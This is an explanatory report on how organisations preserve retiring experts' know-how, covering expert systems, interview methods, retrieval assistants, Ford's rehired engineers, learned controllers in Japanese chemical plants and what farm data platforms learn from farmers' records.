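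Nuclear power faces this problem on a large scale. In December 2025 the International Energy Agency counted 1.7 nuclear workers approaching retirement for every young worker entering, compared with 1.2 across the economy. In its *MADE for Nuclear Workforce Development Strategy* (2026), the Canadian Nuclear Association expects about a quarter of Canada's core technical nuclear workers to reach retirement age within five years. Some will stay on, and 44% of the workforce is 40 or younger, but replacements for specialised roles take a long time to train and license. POWER Magazine points out that employers must learn how people actually do the work before they can pass that knowledge on to new hires.

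### Turning an expert into rules

Companies first tried to save retiring experts' knowledge with computers in the 1980s. Aldo Cimino had spent more than four decades at Campbell Soup and knew better than anyone how to fix the towers that sterilise its cans. As he neared retirement, the company hired Texas Instruments to build an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from a specialist. Engineers interviewed Cimino about the towers' faults and turned his answers into about 150 rules, which plant staff could consult on a computer.

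Rules of this kind could perform well. MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s, used several hundred of them to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated its treatments acceptable 65% of the time. They rated the treatments chosen by five Stanford faculty members acceptable between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time on the same cases.

The hard part was getting the rules out of the expert. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this the bottleneck of the whole field in 1977, and it became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". An expert might state a textbook rule and then break it on the next real case, so the engineer had to add an exception, which could conflict with an earlier rule. The rules also had to be kept up to date. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which checked that customers' computer orders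 contained the right parts, grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as the products changed.

An expert system kept know-how in a form that people could read and dispute, and it performed well on the faults its rules covered. It left out any know-how that the expert did not think of as a rule.

### Better questions, and working side by side

Cognitive task analysis uses better interviews to draw out what experts know. The interviewer takes the expert through a particular incident instead of asking for general rules, and asks what she noticed, what else she considered and what a beginner would have missed. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this approach in 1993 with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a baby had an infection before the test results arrived. The nurses attributed much of this to intuition, but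 when they talked through individual cases they described specific signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

In a 2014 study of surgeons teaching an emergency procedure to open the airway, Maura Sullivan and colleagues measured how much such questions add. They compared what three experts told their students with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews. When teaching, the experts left out an average of 73% of the decisions. Interviewed afterwards, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questions. Even a structured interview with one surgeon missed about a third of the list, and the list itself contained only steps that some surgeon could state. In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, advice from such interviews helped novices less than steps that a language model drew from experts' replies.

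Mentoring can pass on what neither person would think to mention, as when the Glasgow physicists saw their Russian visitor grease a thread on his nose. But it is slow, reaches only a few successors and can pass on the mentor's bad habits. It also requires the successor to start before the expert leaves. The US nuclear weapons programme learned this when it tried to remake a warhead material after most of the people who had made it were gone.

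### How a current programme works

A programme starts by choosing whom to interview. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, devised a scoring method that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, shared with other operators in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006):

priority = retirement score × position score

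Both scores run from 1 to 5. An employee due to leave this year or next gets a retirement score of 5, and one with about six years left gets 1. A position scores 5 if the knowledge is critical and undocumented, takes years to learn and has no ready replacement. Someone leaving this year whose job is easy to fill might score 5 × 2, or 10. A colleague with three years left whom nobody can replace might score 4 × 5, or 20, which is high enough to call for immediate action.

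The method helps managers use interview time well, but they can only score knowledge they are aware of. The score also forecasts only retirements, not resignations or job cuts.

The programme then records interviews, often on video beside the equipment. A language model can now conduct some of them, basing each question on the last answer. It can read the maintenance history first, ask why the expert replaced a bearing two months early, and spread the questions over many short sessions. But a human interviewer standing at the machine can see the expert lay a hand on the casing and ask what she feels. Neither will learn much if she holds back because she expects the programme to replace her.

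Next, staff link each answer to the equipment it concerns and to the relevant repair records and sensor readings. These links give newcomers context and let engineers check the expert's memory. If she says a bearing tends to fail after cold starts, twenty years of work orders may show whether it does, though many work orders record little more than "adjusted and returned to service".

The linked material usually goes into a search assistant. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts a question the same way and finds the passages with the most similar lists. A language model then uses those passages to write an answer with links to the originals. Staff can read the sources and correct a wrong passage by editing it.

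The alternative is to fine-tune a model on the expert's decisions. This suits judgements the expert has made thousands of times, such as the relevance of news articles at Bridgewater. It works badly for rare faults, because a specialist whom the plant values for solving a problem that comes up once in ten years will leave only two or three examples of it.

Finally, other experts check the answers. They can catch obvious mistakes and record where they disagree, but their review doesn't show whether a newcomer can use the answers. A stronger test would be to keep some past incidents out of the archive and have newcomers diagnose them with and without the assistant. This should happen before the expert leaves, while she can still explain what went wrong.

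### Announcements and results

Few operators have published the results of a test like that. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would install a search assistant made by the start-up Atomic Canyon. Similar tools could serve many plants at once. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes the industry's decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance, which staff need to be able to search. Faster searching is useful, but these tools can find only what somebody has written down.

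EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, found that it needed company procedures to get workers to adopt its advanced document-sharing system, according to Reuters Events' *Knowledge transfer strategies require long-term, digital approach*. The company had thought that the system and plenty of technical support would be enough. It forecast major savings of time and money from recording knowledge as it arises.

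Two European programmes on radioactive waste, EURAD and PREDIS, involve people as well as documents. Carbol, Belmans and colleagues (2026) count almost 1,200 experts and more than 140 students taking part. The programmes bring the generations together, but these figures don't measure how much the students can now do without the experts.

Samuel Kernan Freire and colleagues came closer to a measurement in *Knowledge Sharing in Manufacturing Using LLM-Powered Tools* (2024). They built an assistant that used a factory's documents and notes by its expert operators to answer questions, then tried it out at the factory. Users thought it would help them find information and solve problems faster, but they preferred to learn from a human expert when one was available. The study recorded users' opinions but did not measure whether the factory had fewer stoppages or new operators learned faster.

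### Ford's "gray beards"

The carmaker Ford is the best-known example of a company whose experts left before it had captured what they knew. On 24 June 2026, Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly expected AI and Ford's existing design requirements to produce a high-quality product. According to Assembly Magazine, he said that many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before their knowledge was added to the AI systems. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said that Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems but had not got the results it wanted.

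Over three years Ford had therefore hired about 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards". According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the veterans train younger staff, run mandatory meetings on quality problems and have reprogrammed the AI tools. During early testing, one specialist and his team found that part of a new manual tailgate closure on the Explorer did not work.

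Design requirements are explicit knowledge. They might state how much force a latch has to withstand, but not that a similar latch jammed in the cold three models ago. A tool built on the requirements alone would lack what engineers had learned from earlier failures, which fits Poon's explanation. But the executives, as quoted, don't identify the tools that fell short or explain how the veterans changed them. The veterans may have labelled examples, written rules or simply corrected the requirements.

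In their quoted remarks, the executives said that Ford had expected too much of AI and that experienced people had left, but not that it had let them go because of AI. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, notes that Poon was vague about why they left. Many headlines nevertheless said that Ford had dismissed these engineers to make way for AI. Examples include Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* and Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*.

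Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that Ford said would make it more agile and less bureaucratic. Many of the 350 people were former employees, but others came from suppliers, and Ford said the total also included internal promotions, in a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*.

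Ford has kept using AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that 33 plants use a system of more than 1,000 cameras to check details such as hose and electrical connections. The company told her that AI, combined with deep expertise, was very important to its quality gains.

Those gains were real, at least in new cars. JD Power (2026), a research firm that surveys car buyers, recorded 152 problems per 100 Ford vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership, the lowest figure of any mass-market brand. Ford's figure had fallen by 41 in a year, while the industry average fell by 17 to 175. An industry-wide improvement could therefore explain some of Ford's progress but not most of it.

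The veterans' contribution is much harder to estimate. In its press release, Ford (2026) lists roughly 300 of them as one cause among several and does not mention AI falling short. Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, put those departments under one chief and involved suppliers earlier. Its largest improvement was in infotainment (the screens and software for music and navigation). Engineers who review hardware designs are unlikely to account for much of that, and Ford had also overhauled its software testing. These changes all overlapped with the hiring, so the survey can't separate their effects.

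A 90-day survey is also a poor measure of durability, where decades of experience with failing parts should help most. In June 2026 Ford still had more recalls than any other carmaker in the United States. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator. That is reasonable, because many concern cars designed before the veterans arrived, but it also means the best test of their work hasn't happened yet.

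### A noise nobody has heard before

Ford could hire people who still had the know-how. A plant that has to choose in advance between an archive, a trained model and a successor needs to consider what each could do in an unforeseen situation. Suppose the operator who listened to her pump has retired, and one night, after a supplier redesigns a bearing, the pump begins to whine.

The archive contains a retiring expert's advice to open the valve when the pump knocks. If the pump whines instead, a search for strange noises will probably return that passage because it is the closest match, though the advice may be wrong for a whine. A good assistant will report that it found nothing about whining. It may also find a forgotten note about a problem with another supplier's bearing, but someone has to decide whether the old case applies.

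A model trained on her logs will produce a valve setting for whatever readings it receives. Unless engineers have added a check for unfamiliar conditions, it will give no warning that the readings are unusual. A general language model is more useful here. It was trained on text about many kinds of pump, so it may suggest causes that the operator never met, and if it has access to the plant's data, it can compare vibration readings from before and after the bearing change. But it may not account for the fact that this pump has always run rough in winter, unless someone recorded it.

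A successor who trained beside the operator may not recognise the whine either, but she knows how the pump normally sounds and can tell that something has changed. She can feel the casing, slow the pump to see whether the noise stops, ring the supplier or call her old mentor at home. She may also be wrong. If the pump ran well throughout her training, she may never have dealt with a serious fault. The archive and the language model can then supply cases she has not seen. They will help her more than a stranger, because she can tell which suggestions make sense for this pump. Once she has found the cause, she can add it to the archive.

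## What happens to operators' know-how when learned controllers run a plant?

When a learned controller takes over part of a plant, the operators stop setting the valves there and watch the controller do it. The controller may draw less on their know-how than one would expect, because some of the best-known examples were trained in a simulator rather than on operators' records. Staff at one Japanese plant say they have picked up new ideas from watching their controller. The companies involved have not published any test of whether operators keep their old skill.

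### How operators and automatic loops share the work

A process plant, such as an oil refinery or a pulp mill, turns a steady flow of raw material into products. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. For most of these, an automatic loop adjusts a valve to hold the reading near a target, called the setpoint. The usual kind is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It works from the error e, the gap between the setpoint and the reading:

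valve adjustment = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

Engineers choose the three constants. If a tank should be 50% full but is only 46% full, and K₁ is 2, the first term opens the inlet valve by 8 percentage points. If the level stays low, the sum keeps growing and the valve opens further. The third term responds to how fast the gap is changing, which helps prevent overshooting.

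Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the plant to choose setpoints for its PID control loops. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and APC works poorly during sudden vaporisation or large changes in the raw material. When heavy rain suddenly cools the equipment, for example, experienced operators often have to suspend automatic control and choose valve positions themselves.

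These operators sit in a control room, while colleagues in the field walk round the equipment and report what they find. A database called a historian stores the readings, setpoints and valve positions, often for years. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a fixed limit, regardless of what the operators or the loops are doing. It can stop many accidents, but it doesn't control product quality or energy costs.

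### Pulp mills and cement kilns

Operators were losing some of their know-how long before plants had learned controllers. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, described this in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), drawing partly on American pulp mills that were moving operators away from the machinery and into control rooms. The operators had judged the process by touch, smell and sound, but now had to work out what was happening from numbers on a screen, which Zuboff regarded as a different skill. One manager she spoke to had the impression that people could once run the digesters, the vessels that cook wood chips, when the computer failed, but no longer could because they had lost the feel for it.

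A plant's data historian therefore holds little of what the older operators sensed but much more of what their successors rely on, since it stores the same numbers that appear on their screens.

Around 1980, engineers at the Danish company F.L. Smidth took another approach and wrote a cement kiln controller from the rules that kiln operators used. A cement kiln is a long, slowly turning tube that bakes ground limestone and clay, and it was hard to describe in equations. *Control of a Cement Kiln by Fuzzy Logic* (1982), by Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard, explains the controller. A typical rule might be to cut the fuel slightly if the kiln is hot and oxygen is low. Fuzzy logic allows such conditions to be partly true. If "hot" is true to degree 0.6 and "oxygen is low" to degree 0.3, the rule applies with the smaller strength, 0.3, and the controller combines its output with that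 of the other rules.

An operator could read these rules and dispute them, and an engineer could then change one. But like the expert systems of the same period, the controller contained only the knowledge that operators could put into words.

### Learning from the operating history

A learned controller can capture more than operators can state if the plant's data historian holds enough of their work. Suppose engineers want a controller for a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. They first extract the sensor readings and the operators' moves and line them up in time. Laboratory results may arrive hours late, so the engineers match each one to its sampling time. They also remove faulty readings and data from shutdowns, and mark which control loops were in automatic.

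Next they decide whether the model should predict the operator's next move, which is behavioural cloning, or how the column will respond to each possible move. In the second case, another program searches for the move with the best predicted result. This predictive controller uses the operators' past choices as experiments on the column, so it may select a move that no operator ever made.

Engineers then test the model on months of data left out of its training and have it advise the operators for a while before they let it control the valves within fixed limits.

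Neither kind of model can learn well from the records, partly because good operators prevent most upsets, so the records contain few examples of them. If a column has two six-hour upsets a year, they take up 12 of its 8,760 hours, or about 0.14%. A model could be useless in every upset and still match the record more than 99% of the time.

Operators' moves are also correlated with the disturbances they were responding to and with the actions of control loops already running. Suppose rain cools the column by 5 degrees and the operator adds enough steam to recover 4. The plant's data historian then records more steam and a column that is 1 degree cooler. If the rain wasn't measured, it is an unobserved confounder, and a predictive model may learn that steam cools the column. Exact timing can help, because the temperature starts to fall before the steam increases, but an automatic loop may react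 so fast that the order is hard to see. Moving one valve on purpose and measuring the response is more reliable. Plants do run such tests, though nobody wants to cause a serious upset just to collect data.

Finally, the data historian doesn't record what the operator smelled, or what a colleague told her over the radio. Some of this context is written down elsewhere. In its *進捗報告* (2024), a progress report to a government-industry council on plant safety, the rubber maker ENEOS Materials said its shift handover logs, patrol records and operating data were among the records that were spread across several systems and that it would like to manage together.

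### Learning in a simulator

A simulator, a program that calculates how the plant would respond, avoids some of these problems. Engineers build it from design information and the laws of physics, and they can use it to train a controller through reinforcement learning. The controller can go through thousands of upsets without spoiling any product, and it can move one valve while everything else stays the same.

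The controller then learns from the simulated plant rather than from the people who run the real one, and during training it never encounters anything the simulator leaves out, such as a valve that has begun to stick. Operators' know-how can still enter when engineers decide what to reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology who helped develop Yokogawa's method, said in a Yokogawa statement (2023) that reward design is the key to reinforcement learning and should closely incorporate the industry's knowledge of control.

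### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa tried its method on a column that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. Two valves had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible to save fresh steam. PID and APC had failed at this because the weather kept disturbing the column, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

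The controller learned on a simulator that Yokogawa had built from the plant's design information. The engineers then checked its choices against past operating data and live readings, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage, operators typed in the valve positions it suggested. It then set the valves itself for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that all the product met the standards and that people had to do little more than monitor.

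So operators helped define the problem and judge the answer, and they supplied details of the plant, but the controller developed most of this skill itself and found its own way of moving the valves. Plant staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say the controller sometimes makes moves no human would think of. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a member of the team to ask if they could stop it. Staff now say they are comfortable with it and that people can gain new know-how by watching it.

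The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after running it for nearly another year. Yokogawa says it used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. The comparison is with operators who had to manage two valves by hand, one at a time.

The evidence that the controller can cope with changes to the plant is less clear. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified equipment during a maintenance shutdown. The company later reported that a new version, which its developers had improved using data from the plant, started after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both accounts may be true if the old model would have worked but the new one was steadier. Even so, the model that developers had revised would account for most of the year of stable operation.

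### The Kawasaki refinery

ENEOS, Japan's largest oil refiner, worked with the AI company Preferred Networks on larger units at its Kawasaki refinery. Their first controller ran a butadiene extraction unit for two days. It was trained on past sensor readings and valve moves, supplemented by simulated data, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). A later version has run the unit continuously since January 2023, using 363 sensors for its predictions, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). In January 2024 the companies extended the approach to a crude oil distillation unit with as many as 930 sensors, which ENEOS (2024) described as a world first. This unit has to be steadied whenever the refinery switches crudes.

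| Unit | Operation | Key factors monitored | Valves adjusted | Comparison with manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction | Two days, 2021 | 25 | 12 | None published |
| Butadiene extraction | Continuous from January 2023 | 13 | 9 | More economical and efficient; no figures |
| Crude distillation | Continuous from January 2024 | 24 | 13 | More stable and efficient; no figures |

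Operators contributed more to these controllers than to the one at Yokkaichi, though how much more is unclear. In its Japanese announcement of the two-day trial, ENEOS (2021) said that the system had automated know-how built up over years of experience, namely predicting sensor readings and deciding on valve moves. But a March 2021 collection of case studies from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) describes a model that learns how past process data relate to future product properties and flows, then calculates the settings that should give the best output and energy use.

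If the later controllers work the same way, they learned from operators' records mainly how the plant responds to each move. They may have learned little about why operators chose one move over another. Neither company has published enough detail to show whether this is so.

The FDMA document also requires the system to indicate when plant conditions move outside the range it was trained on, which matters because the record contains few upsets. The document does not report how reliably the system does this.

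Expansion has been slow. In a February 2024 report to the same safety council, ENEOS (2024) called AI for automatic operation particularly difficult, said it expected projects to take a long time, and asked the government to consider long-term funding. An interview published by ENEOS (2026) mentions a plan to use AI in maintenance systems at nine refineries, but the only automatic operation it mentions is at Kawasaki.

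### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa has since applied its method at a much larger site, the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which is owned by the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated controllers were running acid gas removal there. These controllers also learned in a simulator, and engineers introduced them in three phases. Early results showed a 10–15% fall in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and a fall of about 5% in power use. Operators also intervened by hand much less often, though the announcement gave no number for this. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

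The method became a standard function of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main control system, in November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents. Operators can follow the learned controller from their usual console, much as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so learned control may spread well beyond a few showcase plants.

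Honeywell, an American competitor, has designed its Experion Cognition system for a different part of the operator's job, which is detecting abnormal situations early and dealing with them. The company demonstrated the system at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi in June 2026. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports the company's claim that less experienced operators can then run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Such a system would directly give them a veteran's performance while it is working. They might also learn from it, as the call-centre agents did from their assistant, but only if they see its reasoning and still have decisions to make. The announcement mentions potential gains in efficiency and reliability but gives no results for operators' skill.

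### What operators still do

In the FDMA's March 2021 description, the controller at Yokkaichi only made suggestions, and the operator used her experience to judge each one before acting. By early 2022 she was monitoring a controller that acted by itself. Operators still run the rest of the plant and respond to alarms, and they can switch the controller off. Staff also analyse its behaviour and are helping to build a new version, which they hope will keep the liquid level within 2% of its target instead of 5%.

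Companies describe operators' future role in different ways. Yokogawa speaks of operators moving up to "higher-level optimization tasks". In a March 2021 roadmap, ENEOS (2021) expected refineries to run automatically while people monitored them. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the aim as operation "independent of human skills". The FDMA document suggests that people freed by automation could look for equipment faults, which would keep some of them close to the machinery that Zuboff's operators had left.

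There is a good case for the change, because experienced operators are retiring and setting two valves around the clock is tiring work in which people make mistakes. The staff at Yokkaichi had wanted to automate it for years. Operators may also learn from watching the controller, as Go professionals learned from studying Go programs, though they can't rerun a stormy night to compare two valve settings. They could try the controller's unusual settings on the simulator it was trained on, if the company gave them the time and access. None of the published accounts mentions operators doing this.

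Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell the controllers or own the plants. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which resembles journalism, was produced by MIT Technology Review's custom content arm, Insights, in partnership with the software vendor AVEVA. A company that abandons a learned controller has little reason to announce it, so the failures are probably missing. The strongest evidence is continued use, because a plant is unlikely to keep a controller for years if it spoils the product. The companies reported to the safety council in 2024 that the controllers at Yokkaichi and on Kawasaki's butadiene unit were still in use, and that ENEOS Materials had begun a second project.

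However, the controllers' continued use is weak evidence of whether operators have kept their know-how. The companies have not reported how often people switch the controllers off, how the controllers behave in a serious upset or whether anyone still practises setting the valves. Staff at Yokkaichi say that if something goes wrong, they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. For those two valves, normal operation meant an experienced person setting them by hand. The operators who phoned in 2022 to ask about stopping the controller had set the valves themselves, but a colleague hired since then may never have done so through a winter storm.

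## Who holds farmers' know-how once farm platforms learn from it?

Farmers keep their own know-how, at least at first, but the companies that run farm platforms hold whatever their models learn from thousands of farms. A farmer who leaves a platform can usually take her records, but not what a model learned from those records. Unlike plant operators, whose employers own the logs, many farmers run their own business and send their records to an outside company, which may also sell them seed, chemicals or machinery.

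Farm platforms are online services that collect data from farm machines and return maps and advice. Two well-known ones are John Deere's Operations Center and Climate FieldView, which belongs to Bayer, a maker of seeds and pesticides.

### One season on a maize farm

Suppose a farmer grows maize. In winter she uploads her field boundaries and soil tests, then chooses a seed variety and a seeding rate for each field. In spring her planter logs how many seeds it drops and where. In June she applies nitrogen fertiliser, and the machine logs the rate at each spot. At harvest a sensor in the combine measures the flow of grain, and a computer works out the yield:

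yield = grain flow ÷ (speed × width of cut)

A combine that moves at 2 metres a second and cuts a strip 9 metres wide harvests 18 square metres a second. If 18 kg of grain pass the sensor each second, the yield is 1 kg per square metre, or 10 tonnes per hectare.

These readings need cleaning. Grain takes several seconds to reach the sensor, so when the driver brakes, the computer divides the earlier, heavier flow by the new, lower speed and overstates the maize yield at that spot. *Leveraging digital agriculture for on-farm testing of technologies* (Puntel, Thompson and Mieno, 2024) describes software that flags such readings in Nebraska field trials. The software also has to fill in missing records, because a machine that applies no fertiliser logs nothing. A farmer who skips a patch on purpose may therefore leave the same gap in the data as a machine that failed to record.

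A model uses all this to estimate how each part of a field responds to seed or fertiliser. The platform returns a prescription, a map of how much the machine should apply at each spot. The farmer can accept, edit or ignore the prescription.

| Step | What the platform receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Soil mapping | Test results by location | Measurements, at spots that she or an adviser chose |
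| Planning | Variety, seeding rate, zones within fields | Her judgement |
| Planting and fertilising | Amount applied at each spot | Machine readings of her choices |
| Growing season | Weather, satellite images | Readings only |
| Harvest | Yield and moisture at each spot | Readings only |
| Prescription | Her edits to the map | Her judgement |

The platform receives the farmer's choices, mostly without her reasons. A model that predicts yields uses those choices as experiments on the land rather than trying to copy them, much as predictive controllers use operators' past valve moves, and it can make the same mistake. If farmers plant more thickly on better ground and the soil maps miss some of the difference, the quality of the ground is an unobserved confounder, and the model may attribute to the extra seed some yield that came from the soil.

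### What the model and the farmer each know

For nitrogen, the most profitable rate is the one at which another kilogram would cost as much as the extra grain is worth. Suppose the yield in one part of a field, in tonnes per hectare, is

yield = 6 + 0.05N − 0.00015N²

where N is kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. If nitrogen costs $0.90 a kilogram and grain sells for $180 a tonne, each kilogram has to add 0.005 tonnes of grain to pay for itself. The next kilogram adds about 0.05 − 0.0003N, which equals 0.005 when N is 150. Where the soil already supplies more nitrogen, the 0.05 might be 0.035, and the best rate falls to 100.

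A farmer can't easily find these numbers alone. If she applies one rate to the whole field, each harvest gives her one point on the curve, and the curve changes with the weather. She may see 40 harvests in her career. A platform can collect data from thousands of harvests in one autumn, including some from soils she has never farmed and varieties she has never grown.

The farmer knows things that the platform's records leave out. A drain has collapsed under the north corner, cattle used to stand by the old gate, and the poor yield in one strip four years ago came from a blocked nozzle. She also knows whether she will have a driver in the second week of June. Much of this is what Scott calls metis. Some of it is easy to record. For example, the platform could ask her to mark the drain on a map.

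Her attitude to risk is harder to include. The formula above finds the best rate for one set of prices and one kind of weather. A farmer with a loan to repay may prefer a lower rate that earns less on average but loses less in a drought.

### Prescriptions against farmers' own practice

Good farmers are hard to beat at choosing a single nitrogen rate for a whole field. *Future Farm* (2023), from Australia's grains research body, GRDC, reports that simple calculations from one sensor could match them. Where the farmer's single rate is already close to the best, further gains have to come from varying the rate within the field. In *Digital strategies for nitrogen management in grain production systems*, Colaço, Whelan and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen methods, from simple nitrogen budgets to machine learning, and described the past benefits of such tools as "equivocal".

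Trials in South Africa suggest that varying seeding rates could bring large gains. Kriel's *Precision agriculture pays off when backed by data and sound agronomy* reports results from 30 maize trials that compared farmers' usual seeding rates with the most profitable ones.

| Seeding rate | Seeds per hectare | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Extra profit per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's usual rate | 35,365 | 7.55 | – |
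| Best single rate | 44,537 | 8.25 | R549 |
| Best rate for each zone | 52,829 | 9.28 | R7,990 |

However, the researchers calculated the two "best" rates from the trial data and never planted fields at them, so the table shows what farmers could have earned with hindsight. A real prescription has to be ready before anyone knows how much rain will fall. In these trials, heavier planting and fertilizing generally paid off in wet seasons, while lower inputs often reduced the financial risk in dry ones.

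Commercial tools can lead to nitrogen rates that differ widely from a farmer's own and from each other. In a trial on one Nebraska farm, reported by the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, the farmer applied an average of 136 kg of nitrogen per hectare on 15 July 2022. A model called Adapt-N recommended 71 kg for the same date, and a sensor that estimates the crop's needs from its leaves led to 47 kg. The farmer and the tool can also both be wrong. Puntel and colleagues show a field where the farmer's rate and a model's rate were both too low in two of the three places they checked.

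How much a tool helps depends partly on the field. Paccioretti, Puntel and colleagues (2025) found that sensors outperformed maize growers' own practice where the field was moderately or highly variable, while results for wheat were less predictable. David Bullock, an economist who works on large on-farm trials, told *Strip-Till Farmer* in "How to Do Your Own On-Farm Precision Ag Experiments" that varying the rate often doesn't pay on uniform land. He also called many commercial prescriptions "really not very good", because the data behind them usually come from other farmers' fields. Bullock's project promotes trials on a farmer's own land, so he has an interest in the comparison, but a model trained on other fields would indeed have no data on the collapsed drain.

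Buying more technology does not reliably help either. According to RFD News' *Precision Agriculture Returns Vary Widely Across Farm Operations*, Purdue University researchers studied 17 combinations of tools and found meaningful efficiency gains from only two: automated steering, and yield monitors used with grid soil sampling. A farmer therefore still needs enough skill to recognise a bad prescription.

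### Seed fads in Warangal

In *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (2007), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone draws on several years of fieldwork in a district of southern India to study how farmers can lose this kind of skill. He describes farming skill as the ability to use a technology well under changing conditions. Farmers build it by learning from the results of their own choices, which he calls environmental learning, and from teaching and imitation, which he calls social learning. The two normally support each other. For example, a farmer copies her neighbour's choice of seed because she assumes that someone has seen it do well.

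Farmers in Warangal could no longer reliably link their choice of seed to their results. Stone's survey of 37 shops found 125 brands of cotton seed on sale between 2003 and 2005. Of the 78 brands sold in 2005, only 24 had been available two years earlier. Some packets contained the wrong seed, and some brands were the same seed under different names. Insect attacks and water supply varied so much from place to place that they could hide any difference between seeds.

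Few farmers ran experiments. In 2003, 59% of their seed choices were brands they had never planted before, and they typically planted the new seed on all their cotton land. Farmers in a classic study of hybrid maize in Iowa had first tried it on about 30% of their maize land. A brand could be the favourite in one village while hardly anyone planted it in the next village, which had the same soil and climate. Favourites also seldom lasted. In the village of Tekumatla, one brand rose to almost 40% of choices in 2004 and fell to 4% the following year. In 2005, the genetically modified seed RCH-2-Bt made up 45% of all choices. Of 280 growers who said they knew its boll size, only 44% correctly said medium.

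The economist Matin Qaim had seen Indian farmers drop genetically modified cotton and take it up again, and regarded this as normal learning. Stone replied that neither farmers nor seed sellers could point to anything about the plants that explained such local, short-lived fashions. He had no record of how skilfully farmers chose seed before these problems began, so his evidence that they were learning little at the time is stronger than his evidence that their skill had declined. In Saireddipally, a village of better-educated settlers, fashions changed more slowly and farmers were somewhat more likely to try a new seed on a small area first.

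Stone gives three causes of deskilling among farmers: a technology has inconsistent effects, farmers can't tell what they are using, or it changes faster than they can learn. He also distinguishes farmers from deskilled factory workers. A fast-food worker with an automated fryer doesn't need to know how to cook, but a farmer who has stopped learning about seeds still has to choose which to plant every year.

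### Do prescriptions stop farmers learning?

American farmers gave up some of their judgement to seed companies long before software existed. Stone cites the historian Deborah Fitzgerald, who found a 1936 catalogue in which a company told farmers, "You may not know which strain to order," and offered to choose for them. Many of these farmers had previously developed their own maize varieties.

Prescriptions can create all three of Stone's obstacles. The same seeding rate gives different yields in wet and dry years. A company may update its model without changing the product's name, just as one brand name in Warangal could cover different seeds. And if the model changes every winter, the farmer sees only one harvest from each version.

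A prescription can also remove the comparison she would learn from. Suppose it puts 80,000 seeds per hectare on her good soil and 60,000 on her poor soil, and the yields are 11 and 7 tonnes per hectare. She can't tell how much of the difference comes from the seeding rate. If she plants one strip at 70,000 across both soils and it also yields 11 tonnes on the good soil, she has evidence that the extra 10,000 seeds per hectare there were wasted. One strip could mislead her, so she would need to repeat the test.

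In this respect she is much better off than the Warangal growers. Her seed is reliably labeled, her planter records where it used each seeding rate, and her combine measures the yield. The equipment that carries out prescriptions also makes experiments easy to run.

In the Nebraska project, Puntel and colleagues worked with more than 80 growers, who each chose a nitrogen tool and tested it in strips beside their usual practice. Small blocks with a range of nitrogen rates showed what the best rate would have been. The researchers processed the data, discussed the results with each grower and compensated them for the costs and risks.

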